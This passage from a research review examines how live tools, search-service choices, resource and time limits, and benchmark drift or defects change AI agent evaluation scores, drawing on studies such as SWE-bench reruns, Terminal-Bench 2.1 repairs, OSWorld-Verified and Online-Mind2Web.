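Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, did include that check. They called 59 tools on 16 MCP servers three times each with the same inputs, and repeated the calls at intervals for 77 days. Before comparing results, they removed fields that always change, such as timestamps. At the start, 35 tools gave the same result all three times, although ten of these returned only error messages. A day later, the results of 12 tools were different, but only four differed by more than their own initial variation. Two others appeared to change because of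 a fault in the test program. By the end, seven of the 59 tools (12%) had changed.

That is far below the 67% in *DynamicMCPBench*, but Chen and colleagues counted tools instead of calls, and they generated test inputs automatically from each tool's description. Several of their servers read local files or databases, which change only when someone edits them. The calls in *DynamicMCPBench* came from completed tasks, and 88% of its tasks read live data. The 67% is therefore probably closer to what an agent would encounter in ordinary use, though nobody can tell how much of it is drift without the immediate repeats.

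### Searching and looking up

An audit of YouTube's API suggests a difference between searching for items and looking them up. For *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) ran the same searches about every five days for 12 weeks. The searches covered six subjects, including the Brexit referendum and the 2014 football World Cup, and requested only videos published in a fixed four-week period in the past, so new uploads could not affect the results. They also requested results sorted by date, so changes in relevance should not have mattered either.

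Even so, the Jaccard overlap with the first collection fell as low as about 0.3, so the two sets had only 46% of their videos in common. Efstratiou suggests that YouTube returns a sample that depends on the date of the request. Deletions do not explain the differences, because later collections also contained old videos that earlier ones had missed. Nor does the limit of 50 results per page, because no hourly search returned more than 31 videos. Videos also tended to stay in or out of the results for several collections in a row, so two searches made minutes apart would probably have made the tool look more stable than it was.

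Requests that named a particular video returned more consistent results than searches did. For videos that appeared in both the first and last collections, the sets of comments overlapped by at least 0.97. An agent that already knows a document's identifier may therefore get much steadier results than one that has to search for it again.

### Why silent change is harder to notice

A broken call usually returns an error, so the harness can log it, the agent can try again, and a training program can remove the affected rollout. A changed result is harder to detect because it arrives in the usual format with the usual success status, and the agent has no earlier copy to compare it with. The agent carries on, and the tester records an ordinary score. Someone can discover the change only by repeating the call and comparing the new result with a saved copy of the old one.

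Recording version numbers is not enough to make a tool's results reproducible. Chen and colleagues fixed the version of every server they tested and measured change in the tools' output on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The output of one tool, which recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, had changed by 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days. Its version number stayed the same because it describes only the installed program, which just passes requests to an online service. Three other tools returned different error messages after the researchers had to reinstall the same versions of their servers, which depended on a software library whose version was not fixed.

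A silent change can also alter what a call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two versions of GitHub's MCP server that accept the same request to create a code repository. If the request gives only a name, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. A test that checks only whether the repository exists would pass an agent under both versions, even if the agent had published confidential code.

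### Search tools that write answers

Some search services, including Microsoft's replacement for its Bing interface, now return a written answer with citations. Such a tool contains its own language model, so repeating the call measures the search and the model together. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran the same prompts ten times through a commercial system, and acknowledges that its results do not show whether the system found different pages or summarised the same pages differently.

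The sources cited in AI-written answers seem to vary more between repeated calls than ordinary search results do. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same queries twice and found that the sources in Google's AI-written overviews were less consistent than its ordinary results. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports typical overlaps between repeated answers of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity, compared with about 0.62 for the nearly simultaneous top-ten lists in *DR Tulu*. The true gap may be larger, because the overlaps for AI-written answers were measured by website instead of by page, and two answers can cite different pages of the same website.

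These services may also answer without searching the web. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) sent the same prompts to four services up to ten times in one day, and about a quarter of the answers had no citations. More than half of ChatGPT's answers had none, because it often answered requests for definitions without searching.

When *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) repeated queries to a generative search service on Reddit, the service usually returned either exactly the same posts or a substantially different set. The median overlap of 0.60 hides this split, since few pairs of responses fell in the middle. An agent that uses such a tool would have many rollouts with no variation and others with a great deal. The answers varied less in meaning than in their sources. For smaller communities on the site, the median overlap in sources fell to 0.43, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell only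 from 0.91 to 0.89.

Answers can be similar in meaning on average and still contradict each other on particular questions. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated queries after five minutes and after 24 hours and found substantial instability in whether the answer was yes or no. It tested both temperature zero and each model's default temperature.

### Changed results and changed success

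Repeated calls measure how much an agent's inputs change, but not whether the agent succeeds more or less often. If four of ten search results change, the agent may do equally well because the answer is on a page that both lists share, but a single new result may decide the task if it is the only one with the answer. An agent can also recover from a poor result by searching again, or get further off track by following a false lead. The re-query study by Badshah and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect on outcomes, but its judge reads the results of one fixed search per question and does not choose what to do next.

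Even a grade for the finished task may not reveal the effect. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues secretly replaced some of an agent's tools with imitations that returned altered values. About 6% of the calls they checked were corrupted, spread over 15 of the 16 tasks. A program that detected and blocked many of the imitations reduced the affected tasks to nine, but the agent's measured success did not change. The altered values may not have mattered to most tasks, or the grading may have been too coarse to detect their effect.

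## Experiments on test scores: repeated runs and changed components

Only complete test runs can show how much variation in tools changes an agent's score. Some researchers repeat a test under the same settings and measure the spread of the scores, which includes the model's own randomness as well as any variation in the tools. Others change only one component, such as the search service or the memory limit, to see how sensitive the score is to it.

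### Ten runs of the same coding test

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same coding test ten times with each of twelve setups. The test was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bug-repair tasks and checks each repair with unit tests. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2. Each model worked in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the one its developers suggest and zero. This produced 60,000 rollouts with 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives the average score of the ten runs and their standard deviation:

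| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

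Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so someone who ran the test once could have reported any score between them. This gap tends to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better basis for comparison. The median standard deviation was about 1.5 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for any combination of model and harness, and it rose for four of the six. The increases may be due to chance, since a standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Either way, testers cannot rely on temperature zero to make an agent's score repeatable. The setting can also lower the score, and DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

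An agent with a 34% chance of success on each of 500 tasks would have scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points by chance alone. All twelve observed standard deviations are below the value that this calculation gives for their setup, because real tasks differ in difficulty and an agent nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. The spread therefore looks like independent noise, the $e$ of the earlier equation. There is no sign of a shift that moves whole runs together, although a small one could go unnoticed.

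Results on individual tasks were less dependable than the averages suggest. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

### Where two runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of rollouts token by token to find the first difference. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token after the shared prompt at the suggested temperature, and at the 56th at temperature zero. Across the models, the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the rollout.

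In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one planned to search for the class, and the other planned to check the source code. The first run guessed a file, searched only there, and later inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

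An agent that has written only a few dozen tokens usually has not received a tool result yet, so these first differences must come from the model. Tools may add variation later, but comparing the rollouts cannot isolate it, because by then the agents are making different calls. The total spread is therefore a rough upper limit on the variation from tools. That variation was probably small in this test, since the agents mostly read and edited files in a local copy of the software.

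### Repeated runs with live search

Mustahsan and colleagues repeated runs of agents that search the live web, where the tools could contribute more. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions in GAIA, and ran a wider set of models 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, whose answers require facts from several documents. They summarise consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

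$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the average scores of different questions, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated attempts at the same question. Suppose two agents both score 50%. The first always solves the same half of the questions, so its ICC is 1. The second has an even chance of solving each question, so its ICC is 0, and a single attempt gives no information about which questions are hard for it.

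GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 on the three difficulty levels of GAIA, and GPT-4o had 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. On the hardest level, however, the ICC is misleading. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of those questions correctly, so its scores barely differed from question to question and $\sigma_b^2$ was close to zero. Its scores also varied less than GPT-5's from attempt to attempt, because it nearly always failed. The published figures imply a $\sigma_w^2$ of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5.

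For someone who wants to repeat a score, $\sigma_w^2$ is the more useful number. Averaged over all 165 questions, it was about 0.065 for both models. A single run through GAIA would then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.065}{165}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2.0 points. That is larger than the median of 1.5 in the coding test, but the difference comes from the number of tasks. Per task, the live-search agents were not noticeably more erratic than the coding agents.

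On FRAMES, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.74 with web search and 0.71 without it, so access to a live tool did not make its results less consistent. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's search version is a separate model, and it scored 25 points higher. Better evidence can also make an agent more consistent, which might offset any variation the search engine added.

Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 short factual questions, using the search tools they had built for DR Tulu, and 29.3% of the final answers changed. They discuss this under variation from inference, meaning the model's text generation. But both runs called live tools, and their repeated Google queries had returned different results seconds apart, so the 29.3% includes variation from both the model and the tools. It also overstates how many answers switched between right and wrong, because two different answers can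 both be wrong. Even if all 88 changed answers had switched, each in a random direction, the score would typically have moved by only about 3 points.

The grader added a little variation too. When GPT-4.1 graded one set of answers to these questions twice, the scores were 67.67% and 66.33%, a net difference of four questions. On two benchmarks that call for longer answers, the two gradings differed by at most 0.25 points.

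None of these experiments separates the variation caused by the tools from the variation caused by the model. That would require either a second set of runs in which every repeated tool call returns a stored result, or serving software that makes the model's outputs repeatable, so that any remaining variation comes from the tools.

### Changing the search service

Scores can differ much more between setups than between runs of the same setup. *Bathys* (2026), a paper on agents that search the web at length, warns that changes to search tools, prompts, retry rules or budgets can change scores substantially even when the model stays the same. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap almost twenty times the standard deviation between runs. Those harnesses differ in many ways, including a limit of 500 tool calls in one and 100 in the other, so the comparison doesn't show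 which differences mattered. Experiments that change a single component are easier to interpret.

Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, tested their agent, OpenHands-Versa, with three search services. On the 165 GAIA validation questions, it scored 56.96% with Brave, 58.18% with Exa and 64.24% with Tavily, which correspond to 94, 96 and 106 correct answers.

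Soni and colleagues attribute the difference to the snippets, the short texts shown with each search result, which the agent reads to decide which pages to open. Brave takes its snippets directly from the page, while Exa and Tavily provide summaries written by a language model, which often make it unnecessary to open the page. These summaries are sometimes wrong. In one task, the agent had to find the first place named in the Book of Esther and then identify its prime minister in April 1977, and it failed because it relied on an incorrect summary. Tavily also returns one written answer per query, based on all the results, and Soni and colleagues found this more accurate than the summaries of single pages.

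If that explanation is right, the three search tools in the experiment differ in more than how they rank web pages, because Tavily also uses a second language model to process some of the material the agent would otherwise read itself. Soni and colleagues did not run the agent with Tavily's written answer switched off, which would have tested this explanation.

They also report only one score per service. If OpenHands-Versa varied between runs as much as GPT-5 did on the same questions, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Tavily's 7.3-point lead over Brave would then be unlikely to be luck, even after accounting for it being the largest of three differences. The 1.2-point gap between Exa and Brave amounts to two questions and could easily be luck.

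*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* reports a more tightly controlled comparison, with Tavily's written answer turned off. A GPT-5.4 agent answered 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a set for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. Only the search service changed between runs, while the prompt, budget and page reader stayed the same. The agent got 25 questions right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl.

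Tavily no longer led Brave, as one would expect if its earlier lead had come from the written answer. But this test was small and used different agents and questions. The 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from −9 to +9 questions, so the gap could still be as large as the one on GAIA.

The services gave the agent quite different evidence. Before the agent opened any page, Brave's results supported the correct answer on 30 questions, compared with 16 for each of the other services. Brave also returned more text, with a median of about 7,800 tokens per question compared with 2,700 for Firecrawl. The agent opened pages on 81% of questions with Firecrawl and 65% with Brave.

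Brave's extra evidence did not produce more correct answers, apparently because the agent often failed to use it. With Brave, the text of the correct answer appeared in the retrieved material for 57 of the 75 questions that the agent got wrong. This count overstates how often the agent had the evidence it needed, since a short answer such as a number can match by coincidence. In one of the clearer cases, a question about the singer Blake Shelton, one snippet listed the five relevant winning seasons, but others nearby repeated his lifetime total of nine wins, and the agent answered nine.

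Of the 100 questions, the agent answered only 10 correctly with all three services, but 44 with at least one. The paper presents this as evidence that the choice of service changes which questions the agent solves. However, the agent ran only once with each service, and the questions it solves would also vary between runs with the same service. On average, the results with two services differed on about 23 questions. The variance that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on FRAMES implies that the results of two attempts at the same question with the same service would differ about 18% of the time. Much of the apparent difference between services may therefore be run-to-run variation.

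Timing may also have influenced the results. The three sets of runs took place one after another within about two hours on 17 May 2026, so a slow period could have affected one service but not the others.

### Changing the page reader

Shao and colleagues swapped the tool that turns a web page into text. They had trained DR Tulu with Crawl4AI, a reader that runs on the researcher's own machines, to save money, and tested it with Jina, a hosted service, to match earlier work. To check whether the mismatch mattered, they tested the finished agent with both:

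| Page reader | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl4AI | 54.2 | 76.4 | 87.8 | 45.4 | 66.0 |
| Jina | 54.0 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 45.3 | 65.5 |

The largest difference between readers was 0.8 points. The agent's headline scores, 52.8 on HealthBench and 88.3 on SQAv2, also come from tests with Jina, but they differ from the Jina scores in the table by 1.2 and 1.1 points. Repeating the test with the same reader thus appears to have moved the scores more than changing the reader did.

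### Changing memory and processor limits

In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that changed only the sandbox's resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Its six settings ranged from enforcing each task's specified processor and memory allowance exactly to having no limits. The score was 6 points higher without limits than under the strictest setting.

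Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict resource limits to 2.1% at three times the specified resources. The score changed by just under 2 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution.

When the limits were raised from three times the specification to none, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes can account for at most 1.6 of those points. The rest must come from attempts that would have failed without crashing under tighter limits. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run resource-intensive processes and test suites, and they solved tasks such as compile-compcert more often.

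A modest increase in resources therefore prevents spurious failures, making the test more reliable without making it noticeably easier. A large increase also lets agents succeed with approaches that the original limits would have ruled out, which changes what the test measures. Anthropic recommends setting each container's ceiling somewhat above its guaranteed allowance, choosing the gap so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the specification met that condition, and the Terminal-Bench maintainers later used the method to set resources for version 4.0.

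Requiring scores to agree within noise is a weak test if the tester makes few runs, because a real difference of 2 points would often pass. Many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard differ by no more than that. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

The effect also depends on the tasks. Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by only 1.54 points with five times as much memory. Those tasks need less memory, so fewer attempts come near the limit. On Terminal-Bench, other Anthropic models also scored higher with more resources, though by different amounts.

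### Injecting faults

Outages and broken pages are hard to study on live websites because the experimenter can't choose when they happen. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, created them on purpose by placing a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the website. The proxy decrypts each reply and either passes it on or replaces it with a fault, without changing the website. An experimenter can apply a fault to a particular address, to every third visit or at random.

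The researchers tested three kinds of fault. A network error delayed the page by ten seconds and then showed an error page. A server error returned status code 500. The third fault delayed the page's scripts by ten seconds, so some buttons and images appeared broken. A human would probably reload the page in all three cases, and they expected a capable agent to do the same.

The experiments used 660 tasks from WebArena, which runs copies of websites in containers; 112 from REAL, which hosts replicas of popular sites on the internet; and 643 from WebVoyager, which uses live sites. The agents ran without a proxy, with a proxy that injected no faults, and with a proxy that injected each fault. The run without faults served as a control because the proxy itself might slow the connection or alter the agent's behaviour. Success rates fell significantly when the proxy injected faults.

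This is direct evidence that tool failures lower scores, since the faults were the only planned difference between the conditions. But the size of the drop depends on how often the experimenter injects a fault. To estimate the effect on an ordinary test, one also needs to know how often such faults occur naturally. If $q$ is the share of tasks that meet a fault, $p_0$ is the success rate without one and $p_1$ is the success rate with one, the score falls by

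$$q\,(p_0 - p_1)$$

Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks without faults and 30% of tasks with them. Its score falls by 1 point on a day when faults affect 5% of tasks, and by 6 points on a day when they affect 30%. An agent that reliably reloads pages after a fault would lose almost nothing on either day. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer agents may recover more often.

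### Why some changes matter more than others

Changing a component can affect the score only if the agent uses it. About 40% of OpenHands-Versa's tool calls on GAIA were searches, so changing the search service altered much of what it read. On SQAv2, about 90% of DR Tulu's calls went to a dedicated search for scientific papers, so a different web page reader could not have made much difference. But frequent use does not guarantee an effect. On DeepResearchBench, about 55% of DR Tulu's calls were web searches or page visits, and replacing the page reader changed the score by only 0.1 points.

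In that case, the two readers, Crawl4AI and Jina, were probably close substitutes, because both extract text from the same page and the agent learns much the same facts from either. A raw snippet and a written answer differ more, because the written answer already includes an interpretation that the agent would otherwise have to make itself. Memory limits affect only attempts that come near them.

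Sometimes the agent's own weaknesses limit the score. On SealQA-Hard, the GPT-5.4 agent often failed even when its search results contained the answer, so better results would have helped only on some questions. A stronger model might make better use of Brave's additional evidence, and the three services could then produce different scores. The result for a component therefore applies to the agent tested and may change with a different model.

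These experiments also give little evidence of how much one service varies from day to day. Replacing Brave with Tavily changes the form of the results on every task, in the same direction each time. Ordinary variation within Brave might add a useful page on one question and remove one on another, and much of that cancels out over 165 questions. Daily changes in the score could therefore be much smaller than the 7-point gap between services. However, an unannounced change that affects every query, such as a provider sending written summaries instead of raw snippets, could have as large an effect as switching to another service.

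### How many runs a 2-point difference needs

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a tester needs to distinguish two agents. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the agents, the number of runs for each agent is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The two $z$ values set the acceptable risks of error. With 1.96 and 0.84, the tester has a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal agents and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\Delta$. For a difference of 2 points and the median standard deviation of 1.5, this gives

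$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 1.5}{2}\right)^2 \approx 8.8$$

or nine runs per agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The first three rows below are from Bjarnason and colleagues, and the last applies their formula to the 2.0-point standard deviation that follows from the GAIA data:

| Standard deviation between runs | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
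|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (lowest in the coding test) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 (median in the coding test) | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 (highest in the coding test) | 51 | 13 | 3 |
| 2.0 (live search on GAIA) | 63 | 16 | 3 |

Comparing single runs is an unreliable way to detect a 2-point difference between agents. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents would score at least 2 points apart in about 35% of comparisons. An agent that was 2 points better on average would still get the lower score about 17% of the time.

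Some benchmarks now report more than one run. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents with live search, runs every agent three times on each task and gives the mean and standard deviation. Three runs give a better average than one, but only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to about six times it.

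Nine or sixteen runs can take a lot of compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 80 runs on their own machines, or roughly 44 per run. At that rate, comparing two agents with nine runs each would take about 800 GPU-hours.

The formula includes only noise that is independent between runs, so it leaves out the daily shifts that live tools can add. Anthropic recommends running public coding tests at several times and on several days. Testers who do this can also estimate the daily shift by comparing the variation between days with that within each day. None of these experiments reports that comparison for an agent with live search.

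## Audits of ageing benchmarks and conflicts between published scores

Benchmark tasks can break or change in difficulty after their release, so a published score partly depends on when the test took place. Several teams have rechecked well-known benchmarks to see how many tasks still work. Others have retested well-known agents and obtained scores tens of points below the published ones. Those gaps are far larger than the usual variation of 1 or 2 points between runs, but live tools are only one of several possible causes.

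### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Each consists of an instruction, a sandbox, a reference solution, a program that checks the agent's work, and limits on time, memory and processors. Before release, its developers reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and looked for ways to cheat the checks. Within months, users filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues audited the whole benchmark and found 28 tasks that needed repair. Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes the corrected tasks.

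The most common defect, present in 16 of the 28 tasks, was a mismatch between the instruction and the check. In query-optimize, for example, the checking program required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but this requirement was missing from the instruction. Twelve tasks (43%) had drifted since the release. Eight had environment problems, such as memory or time limits so tight that the reference solution, the checking program or the agents ran into them. Some tasks had more than one defect. Mismatches and tight limits were mostly present at release and stay fixed once corrected, whereas drift recurs because the next package release can break a task again.

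When a task's instruction and check disagree, a maintainer can repair it by either writing the hidden requirement into the instruction or relaxing the check. The AI developer Z.ai, which published its corrected version before version 2.1 came out, added the requirements to the instructions. The makers of version 2.1 more often relaxed the checks, because an instruction that describes the check gives away part of the solution. Two repaired copies of one benchmark can therefore differ in difficulty. Z.ai also changed the sandboxes, for instance by installing a utility that the Claude Code harness crashed without, and reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

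### Finding drift by rerunning the reference solution

AI agents did much of the auditing. One collected the task files, logs of earlier attempts and user reports, a second assigned a defect category and drafted a repair, and a third challenged that verdict. The workflow rebuilt each sandbox and ran the reference solution in it. Human maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

Buchanan and colleagues measured how consistently different models assigned the categories, using Cohen's kappa:

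$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which two auditors agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between two strong coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, was 0.80 on the main defect category. Among three cheaper models, it was 0.55 to 0.77 on whether a task had any defect, about 0.6 on both mismatches and environment problems, and only 0.21 to 0.41 on drift.

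An auditor can find a mismatch by comparing the instruction with the check, but drift often leaves no trace in the task files. An installation command that names no version looks the same before and after a new release breaks it. The auditors also could not look up current package versions, because web search was disabled during this measurement to keep them from reading the public defect reports. Rerunning the reference solution tests for drift more directly. If a program that passed at release now fails in a freshly built sandbox, something around it has probably changed. Buchanan and colleagues therefore rely on the rerun rather than the auditors' labels to detect drift.

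The rerun only finds drift that breaks the reference solution or its check. Suppose a useful page falls from third to thirtieth place in the search results. A reference solution that downloads the page by its address would still pass, although the task would be harder for an agent that has to search for it.

The result also depends on who rebuilds the tasks and when. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes repairs for drift in nine tasks of the developers' own copy of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Only four of these are among the 12 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues list as having drifted. Their audit put two of the other five in different categories and left three unrevised. The two teams may have built the tasks at different times or distinguished drift from other defects differently.

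The audit workflow as a whole flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were finally repaired, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. That makes it useful for sorting tasks but not for deciding on repairs. The comparison also isn't independent, because the workflow helped to choose the repairs. A fairer check used 34 tasks sampled from Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from other benchmarks, all of which people reviewed by hand. They confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks that the workflow flagged and found others it had missed, including one with a wrong reference answer and one with nondeterministic grading.

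### How much of the change in scores came from drift

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Some scores rose by more than 10 points, and the largest change was about 12. The agents' ranking stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

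Drift explains very little of the rise. The paper gives the pass rate of every repaired task before and after, averaged over agents, and grouping these rates by defect gives the following picture:

| Repaired tasks | Number | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 | Effect on the score over all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% | −0.4 points |
| Drift and a mismatch | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% | +0.8 points |
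| No drift | 16 | 28.9% | 50.5% | +3.9 points |

None of the five tasks with the largest gains had drifted. In polyglot-c-py, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers changed the check, which had been rejecting agents' valid solutions. Even if the mixed group's entire gain came from repairing drift, those repairs would account for less than a fifth of the 4.2-point average rise.

The fall in the drift-only group is probably mostly noise. For five of those eight tasks, the maintainers list only a repair to the reference solution, which agents never see, yet pass rates on four of the five moved by up to 7 points. The exception is overfull-hbox, which fell from 53% to 37%. A broken build had left its checking program with nothing to compare the output against, so the program had accepted wrong answers, which raised the earlier scores.

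An agent that finds a package missing can try an older version or write the code itself, while a reference solution is a fixed script that stops at the first error. This probably explains why drift broke so many reference solutions but affected the agents so little. The explanation may not apply to web tasks, where an agent often has no substitute for a page or site feature that has disappeared.

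### Time limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

A slow tool can also cause a failure by using up the agent's time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of failed attempts ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit to up to 32 times its original length. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2. Most of that gap closed with the extended limit. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

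The models in Terminus-2 were therefore mostly slower rather than less able to solve the tasks. When so many attempts end close to the time limit, a congested model provider or a slow download can turn a success into a failure. The experiment does not show how often this happened, because the longer limit allows for any delay, including long reasoning by the model.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a successor to the repaired benchmark, has looser limits. Its maintainers applied Anthropic's method to time limits as well as memory and processor limits, choosing settings loose enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the newest models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, so a limit that is loose for one model can still restrict another.

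The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that every recent model solved in all five attempts, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions had appeared in public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the output limit. A slow live tool is now less likely to cause a failure, but a refused download or a changed package still can.

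### Desktop and web tasks

Web tasks can break in more ways. OSWorld tests agents on a virtual Linux desktop with an internet connection, and its developers spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release in April 2024. Fifteen months later, a team of about ten people had to address about 300 reported problems, which took roughly two months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repairs. The site speedtest.net had removed a CSV export that one task required, and the car-rental site Budget.com had added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. Other sites blocked connections from certain locations, and booking dates had passed.

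Meanwhile, other groups had been fixing tasks in their own copies of OSWorld, and XLANG Lab says some had altered tasks to get higher scores. Two published OSWorld scores could therefore come from different versions of the benchmark.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the repaired version and found that about 10% of its tasks still rely on live data from the internet. The makers had also changed another 10% of the task instructions since the major repair. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, later models will score higher without being better. Maintainers must therefore either leave broken tasks in place or make old scores incomparable with new ones, unless someone reruns the old agents, as Buchanan and colleagues did.

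*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, by Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), provides the most direct evidence of how often the live web causes a recorded failure. They reviewed the screenshots and actions from 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every attempt, and two groups of people checked 104 of them, including all the ones the models disagreed on. In 16 attempts, the agent had succeeded but the checking program had rejected its work. In another seven, the task was broken.

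Five of those seven came from AssistantBench, which asks questions that agents must answer using the open web. The live sites mainly added obstacles for the agents. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then met a CAPTCHA on Google. The sample also included 46 failures from WebArena and VisualWebArena, which run their own copies of websites. None involved a broken task, but in eight the checker had rejected a valid result.

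The sample included only 23 AssistantBench failures, so the true share of failures caused by broken tasks could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. If the observed 22% held for an agent that failed 70 of 100 tasks, about 15 of its failures would have involved a dead or blocked site, though it might have failed some of those tasks anyway. The sample contained no recorded successes, so it can't show how many wrong answers the benchmarks accepted.

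### Three scores for OpenAI's Operator

WebVoyager is a widely used test of agents on live websites, with 643 tasks on 15 sites such as Amazon, Google Flights and Booking.com. By early 2025, several developers were reporting scores close to 90%. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, then tested six agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They had people grade every attempt. Three of the agents also have self-reported WebVoyager scores:

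| Agent | WebVoyager, self-reported | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 points |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 59 points |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 87% | 61.3% | 26 points |

Browser Use was slightly ahead of Operator on self-reported scores, but solved only half as many tasks as Operator on Online-Mind2Web.

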